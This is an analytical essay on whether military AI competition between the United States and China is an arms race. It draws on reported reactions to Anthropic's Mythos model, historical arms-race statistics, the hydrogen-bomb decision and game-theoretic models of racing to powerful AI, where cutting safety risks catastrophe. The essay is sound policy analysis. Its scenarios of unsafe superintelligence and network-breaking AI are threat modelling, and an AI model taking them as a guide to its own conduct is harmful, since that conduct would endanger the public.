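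The idea of talks predated Mythos. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in 2024, and Xi and Trump were due to meet anyway. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that American policymakers gave formal negotiations almost no support. But the officials who linked the renewed interest to Mythos were in a position to know, and they described a change of mind in an administration that had favoured racing.

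So one exposure seems to have encouraged both competition and caution. A tool that can break into foreign networks is attractive to an intelligence agency and, for the same reason, frightening in a rival's hands. The agency's operators and the president's diplomats had different jobs, so they reacted differently to the same facts. Whether exposure appears to start races or calm them depends on whether one counts only the offensive work or only the diplomacy.

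Alarm also made it harder for the government to use Mythos. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that some agencies had trouble from the start because their technology chiefs had no clear direction on how to obtain and use the model. In June the administration placed export controls on Anthropic for national security reasons, and the company pulled back the newest version, Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA lost access as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

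The administration then cleared more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Anthropic's Mythos AI (Park, 2026, *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*). In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately.

### Measurements of speed

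One report of how much Mythos speeds up breaking into networks is disputed. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If accurate, that would suggest Mythos made the work perhaps a hundred times faster. Within days, The Economist's defence editor reported that, according to an unnamed American official, Warner had misunderstood. The work was part of a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its faults. Because the correction relies on a single official, the original figure could be partly right, but nobody has published the details needed to check it.

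Anthropic's own numbers are more solid but measure something different. The company said its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. To know how much faster the partners were working, we would need to know how many flaws they found before, with how many staff, and how many of the new flaws an attacker could use. Most of the partners were also defending their own software, which is a different job from breaking into a hardened foreign network.

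There is even less evidence for weapons science. Weil's "years to months" is a sales claim, and the Genesis target is an ambition. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the AI chips in the United States can produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They also say that either the models are not capable enough for output on that scale to transform national power, or people have not found the right methods. Mythos, which appeared two months after their paper, may have changed that for cyber operations. It is weaker evidence about plutonium or submarines, where researchers have to run physical experiments.

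On this evidence, agencies fairly reliably adopt a model after seeing it do something they already want done. Seeing a new capability plausibly shortens military research on hacking, but that effect is largely untested in other fields. Large new programmes have usually needed something more, such as a war or a costed plan.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The interruption at the NSA in June could serve as a natural experiment, because some teams lost Mythos 5 and others presumably did not. In an invented example, the affected teams might go from finding 40 serious flaws a month to 10, while teams whose tools stayed the same go from 20 to 18. Judging by the second group, the affected teams would probably have found about two fewer flaws anyway, so losing the model would account for about 28 of the 30 missing flaws. An analyst would have to check that the affected teams were not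 finding fewer flaws because they had already found the easy ones.

Warhead programmes would need a longer comparison. If the W93 reached production two years early, the cause might be AI or a 35% larger budget. Dividing the schedule into stages would help distinguish between them. If design and analysis became faster but plutonium cores took just as long to make, that would suggest AI was responsible. Faster production would suggest the cause was money spent on factories.

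Dated budget drafts could show whether seeing a new capability changed what officials asked for. If the $9 billion for chips was already in a draft before April 2026, Mythos did not cause it. If it first appeared a few weeks after a demonstration, the case that the demonstration prompted it would be much stronger. The atomic record is persuasive because historians can compare the dates of the warnings with the dates of the decisions, and AI officials are presumably keeping similar papers now.

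The NNSA may be able to provide the most direct test. It wants AI to shorten the time between experiments, so it has reason to record that time. It could randomly assign AI assistance to half of its comparable experiments and publish the average number of days each group took, without revealing their purpose.

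## Do rival states respond to each other's programmes?

When the NSA finds a use for a new AI model, an arms race follows only if a rival responds by doing something it would not have done otherwise. Two countries can build up their forces for years while paying little attention to each other.

Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who study Greece and Turkey, describe two states arming at the same time as a "mutual military build-up". They call it an arms race only if there is evidence that the two were competing. Without such evidence, the timing may be a coincidence. Each state may have other enemies, a large war elsewhere may have pushed up military spending around the world, or a new technology may have made everyone's old equipment obsolete. Domestic politics can also raise a military budget.

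Comparing rivals with other countries helps to separate these causes. Suppose American and Chinese spending on military drones each grows by 30% a year, while spending in countries outside the rivalry grows by 25%. Most of the American and Chinese growth would then probably come from something that affects every country, such as cheaper parts or the example of the war in Ukraine. The rivalry would explain at most about five percentage points.

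Nioutsikos and his co-authors describe a clear example of such a reaction. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottomans contracted for two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered dreadnoughts in reply, but they would arrive after the Ottoman ones, so Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and Ioannis Metaxas, a senior staff officer, began seriously considering a preventive war. The First World War broke out before they could act, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

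The orders came one after another and were for the same type of ship, and historians know what the Greek leaders feared. Budget figures alone would show the orders but not the plan to attack.

### Spending that moves together

Economists have tried to measure reactions directly by estimating k, the parameter in Richardson's equation for how strongly one state responds to another's arms. Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed these attempts in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and concluded that k is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that it is unsafe to study two countries without considering the others around them.

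In *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found that the two countries' military spending moves together over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model predicts. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have repeatedly found a Richardson-type race. But the political scientist Ido Oren found that this apparent race disappeared when he accounted for how hostile the two countries were to each other.

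These failures do not show that states ignore their rivals, because a state may respond with a different weapon. Most statistical studies test whether rivals buy more of the same thing because that is easier to estimate. Dunne and Smith suspect that lopsided races in the quality of weapons may matter more. For example, if American AI made submarines easy to find, China might respond by putting more missiles on trucks. Its AI spending would not change, so a study of AI budgets would find no reaction.

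### Arms races and war

There is more research on whether arms races lead to war, which affects how worrying it would be if rivals do respond to each other. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races are at least an early warning that a dispute may escalate.

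To decide which disputes came after an arms race, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, worked out how fast it was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' growth rates together. He expected a high score only if both were arming quickly. But 10 × 10 and 50 × 2 both equal 100, so a country that arms rapidly against a rival that hardly reacts can score as high as two countries racing each other.

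Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised the index and the way Wallace counted cases, and tried to replicate the result for major powers between 1816 and 1970. Much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, which he had divided into pairs of opposing countries, so a war between three allies and two enemies would count as six wars. In Diehl's count, war followed 3 of the 13 disputes that came after an arms race and 9 of the 73 other disputes. If arms races made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

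Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a positive link between arms races and escalation whichever combination she used, and removing the most controversial country pairs from the world wars made little difference. Many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

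The table compares their counts with newer data on rival states, in which the measure of build-ups is still provisional.

| Data | Cases | War after an arms race or mutual build-up | War otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 disputes | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 disputes | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 257 disputes | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
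| Newer data on rivals | 2,324 confrontations | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's estimate that 82% of disputes after an arms race end in war now looks far too high. In the larger samples, about a quarter do, which is roughly three times the rate for other disputes.

Studies that start from disputes also miss any arms race that prevented a dispute. Imagine 100 pairs of states that race and 100 that do not. Racing frightens most of the first group into caution, so they have only 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars. The second group has 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. A study of these disputes would find that 30% of disputes led to war after a race and 10% without one, even though racing reduced the number of wars from 5 to 3.

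*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoids this problem by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. It studies strategic rivals, states whose leaders regard each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than those that did not. This is evidence against the deterrence model's claim that military strength makes states safer, at least for conventional arms.

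### Whether hostility causes both

Hostile states are more likely to arm and more likely to fight, so arming and war can go together even if neither causes the other. Suppose 100 pairs of bitter enemies and 200 pairs of less hostile states each have a dispute. War follows 25% of the enemies' disputes and 5% of the others, whether or not the states have been arming. If 80 of the enemy pairs and 20 of the other pairs are in arms races, war follows 21 of the 100 disputes with an arms race (21%) and 14 of the 200 without one (7%). These rates are close to what Sample found, although arming has no effect on the chance of war in this example.

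In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and his co-authors reduced the problem by comparing rivals with other rivals and using a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes. But a rivalry can last long enough for hostility to rise and fall within it. One standard list counts Greece as a strategic rival of the Ottoman Empire, and then of early republican Turkey, from 1827 to 1930. The changes in hostility over that century could have driven both the arming and the wars.

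According to the review by Nioutsikos and colleagues, Sample later found that build-ups before 1946 were linked to war independently of rivalry. She found no such link among major powers after 1945. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that this is hard to test.

A forecaster could still use an arms race as a warning of war, since a sign of hostility is useful even when it does not cause the war. The statistics are much less informative about whether one state armed because the other did. Records of particular decisions are a better source for that question.

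### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) recounts that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but nearly everyone in government was surprised. The United States had been working on the theory of a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", for seven years, without giving it high priority. After the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller and several officials called for the fastest possible programme to develop it.

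The Soviet atomic test of 1949 clearly prompted the American push for a hydrogen bomb. A memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the Atomic Energy Commission had been reviewing its entire programme since the explosion. But Edward Teller had wanted the bomb for years, and the test gave an existing American campaign a much stronger argument.

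The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chairman. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present wanted such an effort. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the bomb, while Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the country to invite others to make the same pledge.

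The six argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that if another country broke the pledge, existing instruments would very probably detect its work by the time it tested a bomb. Supporters of the programme replied that Soviet success was only a matter of time, and that giving up the weapon would make the United States a second-class power at best.

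The committee opposed the hydrogen bomb but wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and tests of "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make an ordinary atomic explosion more efficient. If Truman had followed all this advice, Soviet leaders would have seen the United States give up one weapon while expanding the rest of its arsenal. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer admitted at his 1954 security hearing that the statement he had signed opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself, not only a crash effort.

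On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to an official who attended the final meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. When his advisers said yes, he decided he had no choice. He had no evidence that the Soviet Union was close to a hydrogen bomb, so he was reacting to what it might build.

### What Moscow was doing

Documents released after the Cold War show that Soviet work was already under way. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow, gave Soviet intelligence an account of American hydrogen bomb ideas in March 1948. In June the Soviet government ordered its scientists to investigate. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist, had devised a workable design by the end of that year, months before the Soviet atomic test and more than a year before Truman's announcement.

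On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one. They already had a design and might have received the order that year anyway, but the timing suggests that Truman's announcement at least hurried it.

In his memoirs, Sakharov doubted that American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have changed anything. He thought Stalin and his circle would have seen it as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have continued their own programme either way. Sakharov worked on that programme, but he was not party to Stalin's decisions in 1950, and he was writing decades later. Stalin also died in March 1953, before the first Soviet thermonuclear test, and his successors might have responded differently to an American offer.

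The records contain little evidence that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet programme, but restraint might have slowed it and might not have been very dangerous to try. The United States took 33 months from Truman's announcement to its first full test in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's more limited design in August 1953 and a bomb comparable to the American one in November 1955. If the United States had waited for the 1953 test and then taken the same 33 months, it would have had a comparable bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union, and would still have had a large stock of atomic bombs during that gap. This estimate assumes that American designers would have found the crucial idea as quickly as they did in 1951, which nobody could have guaranteed when Truman made his decision.

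Restraint would probably be harder to arrange for AI. The General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use and that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it. Other countries could therefore tell what the work was for and had a good chance of detecting it. They would have neither advantage with a general-purpose AI model, which has civilian uses and can be tested indoors.

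### The Beijing parade

The clearest recent case for AI began in September 2025, when China used a military parade in Beijing to display several models of drone that could fly alongside fighter jets without a pilot controlling them. According to *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian from April 2026, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such drones lagged behind China's, and they pushed companies to work faster. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making a similar drone, the Fury, in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap.

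The parade can account for at most the three months by which production of the American drone, Anduril's Fury, began early. The Air Force chose Anduril to develop the Fury in April 2024, and the company announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, both before the parade. Production looks like a reaction because the Fury is the same type of drone as those in the parade, production began about six months afterwards, and an official gave the parade's main lesson as a motive. However, Anduril also had commercial reasons to start early.

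The evidence about motive also comes from very few people. Three unnamed American officials described the Pentagon's conclusion, and one explained the early start. Officials who want more money for drones have an interest in saying that China is ahead, though they may still be right. China chose what to put in the parade, and seeing drones carried on trucks does not show how well they fly.

China and the United States had both been working on military AI for years. According to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in 2016, while an animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. The American targeting programme Project Maven began in 2017 because the US military was collecting more drone footage and satellite images than its analysts could look at, a reason that had little to do with China. "We had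 a problem we could not solve without AI," said Jack Shanahan, the general who helped create it.

Wars elsewhere are another possible cause. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the fighting in Ukraine had shown by 2024 how important drones would be, and that the United States failed to learn from it before going to war with Iran. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise production to 300,000 military drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026. Ferguson's article is an opinion piece, but it supports the view of Kempkey and colleagues that smaller wars speed up competition.

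A state may build different kinds of drones for different reasons. A plan for hundreds of thousands of cheap drones is more likely to be modelled on Ukraine, while a plan for a smaller number that can fly with fighter jets is more likely to be a response to China.

The case is also about drones, which other countries can see in parades and factories. It is weak evidence of how governments respond to a rival's frontier models, which mostly run in data centres. The American intelligence agencies' use of Claude Mythos would be a closer test, but only if there were evidence that another country changed its own programme in response.

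### Budgets and the test for a race

Scharre sets the threshold for an arms race at military spending growth of 10% a year after inflation. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, about 1.3% of a national defence request of roughly $1 trillion. Even if all of that had been new money, it would have added only about one and a half percentage points to the growth of the total.

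Total US military spending is closer to the threshold. The 2026 request was about 13% above the previous year, or roughly 10% after inflation, although much of the increase came from a one-off spending law. In January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, an increase that would be far above the threshold if Congress approved it. But the test requires both countries to arm abnormally fast, and China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025. That figure leaves out some military spending, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

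The United States may soon meet the spending threshold for reasons that have little to do with AI, while China's published figures do not meet it. Analysts can't apply the test to AI and autonomy spending alone with much confidence, because the Pentagon spread that spending across many budget lines before fiscal 2026. Some researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that China spends comparable amounts, but its budgets for this work are classified.

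### Evidence from China

Chinese procurement notices give a partial view of the country's military AI programme. Georgetown University researchers Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy studied 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies made public in 2020. They estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The buyers' main interests included intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

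The Pentagon was buying AI for several of the same purposes, but neither side was necessarily copying the other, since any large armed force has engines to maintain and more images than its staff can review. The notices show that Chinese military AI was well under way before the American programmes of 2025 and 2026. Because they also predate ChatGPT and the Beijing parade, they cannot show how China responded to frontier models.

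Qi Haotian, who teaches at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that China and the United States each tend to see the other's new deployments as pressure and then devote equal or greater resources to catching up. He warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term, because both governments want AI to change the balance in their favour as well as to protect what they have.

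If Qi is right, reassurance from Washington would remove only part of China's reason to arm. He also points out that China aims to modernise its armed forces by 2035 and make them world-class by mid-century. Xi Jinping announced those goals in 2017, and they would require a great deal of military AI even if American spending stayed flat. Qi's account of the relationship is informed, but it does not document how China makes its decisions or link any particular American deployment to a particular Chinese purchase.

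Secrecy hides the most important evidence. China would probably respond to an American breakthrough with classified work, which public contracts leave out. The contracts that are public record what a military unit bought but rarely why. American secrecy is also extensive, but American officials talk to reporters and Chinese officials seldom do. Outsiders therefore know more about American reactions to China than about Chinese reactions to the United States, which could make the Americans seem more reactive than they are.

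### Dated decisions

The Pentagon could settle much of the argument about China's parade with its own files. Comparing Anduril's production schedules from August and October 2025 would show whether the company moved its start date after the parade. If the Pentagon's budget drafts added money for every autonomous system, not only for drones like those on display, that would fit general modernisation better than a response to China.

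Analysts could try something similar with Chinese contract notices, which carry dates. If China reacted to Mythos, notices for AI that finds flaws in software should have become more common after April 2026, while notices for AI in logistics followed their earlier trend. If both rose together, the armed forces were probably just buying more AI in general. Analysts would also have to watch for notices that stopped appearing, because China might react to Mythos by classifying the work. The public record would then show fewer purchases while the programme was growing.

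## Does knowing more about a rival's capability make states safer?

If American analysts could read every Chinese contract for military AI, and Chinese analysts every American one, planners on both sides might stop preparing for the worst. McNamara's planners prepared for the worst when they could only guess what Soviet missile interceptors could do. But each government would also learn how far ahead or behind it was, and that could frighten it into cutting corners on safety or attacking.

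Game theorists have modeled these possibilities by describing a rivalry in a few equations and working out what each side would do in its own interest. In some models, openness makes a race safer, and in others it makes the race more dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how likely a side with a small lead is to win.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

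The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of information: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For each level, the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

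In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise that chance to almost 55%, but only 90% of its wins would produce a successful AI, so its overall chance of success would fall to about 49%. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

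If each team knows its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is half that capability, because a weak team knows that it can win only by taking risks. The stronger team still wins. When two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, the higher one averages 1.33, so the winner's safety level averages 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

When both capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between them. Suppose they are 1.2 and 0.8. If the stronger team chose complete safety, it would score 0.2, and the weaker team could beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.5 and scoring 0.3. The stronger team therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead, where the weaker team could not overtake it even with no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 60%, compared with 40% if each team had known only its own capability.

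Now suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.2. The leader can see that it is far ahead and chooses complete safety, whereas with private information it would have accepted a 10% risk. So knowing the gap makes an uneven race safer and a close one more dangerous. In this example, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones, and the average risk over all possible pairs is 42% with public information.

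Other values in the same formulas give different rankings:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Highest capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

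When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Private information then produces a dangerous winner only if both teams happen to be weak, which is rare, while under public information it is enough for the two to be close in capability. But when enmity and µ are both low, as in the fourth row, public information is safer, so knowing a rival's capability does not always increase the danger, even in this model.

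Ignorance of one's own capability is always the safest condition, but it is a strange goal and hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues thought this condition described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The description fits today's developers less well, since they can measure how much their models improve with more computing power.

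### When a small lead may not win

In that race the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two rival states but add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state's chance of winning is

exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

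where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As m grows, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the better performer is certain to win.

If two equally capable states both begin with complete safety and enmity is 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.9 in a race where m is 10, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% and its expected payoff rises to about 0.69. If m is 1, the same cut raises its chance of winning to only 52.5%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.52. Each state is therefore tempted to cut corners only in the first race.

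The effect of disclosure depends on how much luck matters. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. As m falls below 6, luck matters more, and states that know they are close gain little from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because a weak one still expects to lose unless it takes risks.

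The difference is sometimes small. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% under both kinds of information when the better performer is certain to win. In that case, secrecy would barely reduce the risk, while reducing enmity would lower it under either kind of information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is more useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more dangerous near the end. The atomic bomb is an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. On this account, they knew little about Germany's progress, but they had learned that effort would reliably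 bring success, which made speed more valuable.

It is hard to say where AI belongs on this scale. More computing power has steadily improved models, which suggests a decisive race in which the country with more chips wins. But Pruet and colleagues also describe a breakthrough in autumn 2024 that came from a different method, letting models spend more time reasoning before they answered. A laggard that found the next such method could overtake a richer rival. Even so, a government convinced that computing power guarantees victory will behave as if m were high, whether or not it is. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about AI could increase the danger in this way. They relied partly on surveys in which experts thought human-level AI was decades away, but many experts now expect it much sooner.

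Two of their historical examples are suggestive but weak. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. They treat this as a close race that public information made riskier, but a failed satellite launch threatens almost nobody, so the American haste created little shared danger. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, but none of its neighbours was close to building a bomb, so the case can't show that secrecy prevented one.

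### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the basic version of both models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. That seems too optimistic for AI or biological weapons, where a losing laboratory might release something dangerous during a test. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also let the loser's safety level affect the outcome. If the loser's safety level matters as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows any capability, including its own, each state chooses a safety level up to 45% lower than when only the winner's matters. A state's precautions still slow it down just as much, but its rival now gets part of the benefit.

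Disclosure can also affect the leader and the laggard differently. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that learns it is far behind may gamble because it has little to lose. Evidence of a large American lead could therefore calm a mildly competitive government in Beijing but alarm one that sees the United States as a mortal enemy.

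In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side benefits from keeping it. Whether it holds depends partly on the size of the gap between the two sides, so they would need some idea of that gap before they could agree.

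### Pausing out of self-interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team never regards a disaster as worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, drops that limit. It models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be much larger than 1. Pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

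In a simplified version of the model with invented odds, the two states are equally capable, a state that races against one that pauses wins 90% of the time, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.765 − 0.135C, so racing is better only if C is below about 2. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so racing is better if C is below about 22.

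Below 2, both states race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 2 and 22, the states are in Jervis's Stag Hunt, where each wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause too ("Trust"). Above 22, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). In a fourth situation, "Subversion", a confident leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

The range in which trust matters depends heavily on the assumptions. If the losing state's system is as dangerous as the winner's, a state that joins the race adds a second source of catastrophe. The upper threshold then falls from about 22 to about 2.2, and the lower one falls slightly to 1.8. A government that takes catastrophe seriously then has reason to pause even if its rival does not.

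A government may want to know what its rival can do, how dangerous superintelligence would be, and whether anyone can build it at all. In their model, evidence of danger raises C and favours a pause. Evidence that superintelligence is achievable favours racing, because it increases both the hope of winning and the fear of losing. Uncertainty about whether it is possible widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. A demonstration that convinces officials that superintelligence is near and would be hard to control could therefore push them in either direction.

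Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a stable pause now, but argue that one is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is some evidence about American opinion, but very little about how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% figure is a rough inference from surveys of researchers.

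### Forecasts and preventive war

In these race models the danger is an accident, and neither side can attack the other. Pruet and colleagues consider a race in which an attack is possible. One country leads in AI and chooses between racing ahead and accepting an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

A state that is behind in AI has little reason to attack if AI's benefits grow gradually, but much more reason if a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage. Pruet and colleagues add an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few tasks, such as finding software flaws, and ordinary at others.

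A gradual improvement in military planning could have an abrupt effect. Suppose a supply route looks attractive for the first five decisions but leads to encirclement at the sixth. A planner that can see five decisions ahead takes the route, and a rival that can see six can set the trap. The improvement from five decisions to six may be technically small, but it gives one side a set of operations that the other can't avoid.

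The choice between attacking and waiting can be put in numbers. Suppose the lagging state expects 0.30 from attacking now, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome. If it waits, it gets 0.45 if the leader's gains are gradual but only 0.05 if the leader achieves decisive advantage. If q is the chance of decisive advantage, waiting is worth

0.45 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.45 − 0.40q

which falls below 0.30 once q is above 0.375. These figures are invented.

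Suppose this government puts q at 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.37 and it has no reason to attack. If a forecast raises its estimate to 0.5, the value of waiting falls to 0.25 and attacking becomes the better choice. A forecast that lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 has the opposite effect. Either effect can come from an accurate or an inaccurate forecast. For example, a correct estimate of 0.5 could start a war, while a false estimate of 0.2 would keep the peace for now but leave the state unprepared.

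The threshold also depends on what the laggard would lose by attacking. If it could sabotage the leader's data centres without starting a full war, an attack might be worth 0.40 instead of 0.30, and the threshold would fall to 12.5%. A government whose hackers had improved could then find a forecast intolerable that it had tolerated a year earlier.

### The value of a timely warning

So far the lagging state has had only one chance to decide whether to attack. In practice it could wait and attack later if the leader seemed about to succeed. If it were certain to be warned while an attack would still work, waiting would be worth 0.45 when no breakthrough was coming and 0.30 when one was. Waiting would then never be worse than attacking now, however high q was.

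Waiting can be the better choice even when a warning is not certain. At q = 0.5, the chance of a timely warning only has to be above 40%. A government can therefore believe that a decisive advantage is quite likely and still wait, provided it trusts its intelligence services to warn it in time. A forecast that it will get no warning is more likely to provoke it. That is a serious problem if, as Pruet and colleagues fear, a major advance could take place unseen inside a small data centre.

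Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives unclear signals about how far a rival's weapons programme has progressed. In the model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. For AI, this suggests that estimates of when a rival will reach a dangerous capability may be more likely to provoke war than evidence that the rival is pursuing it.

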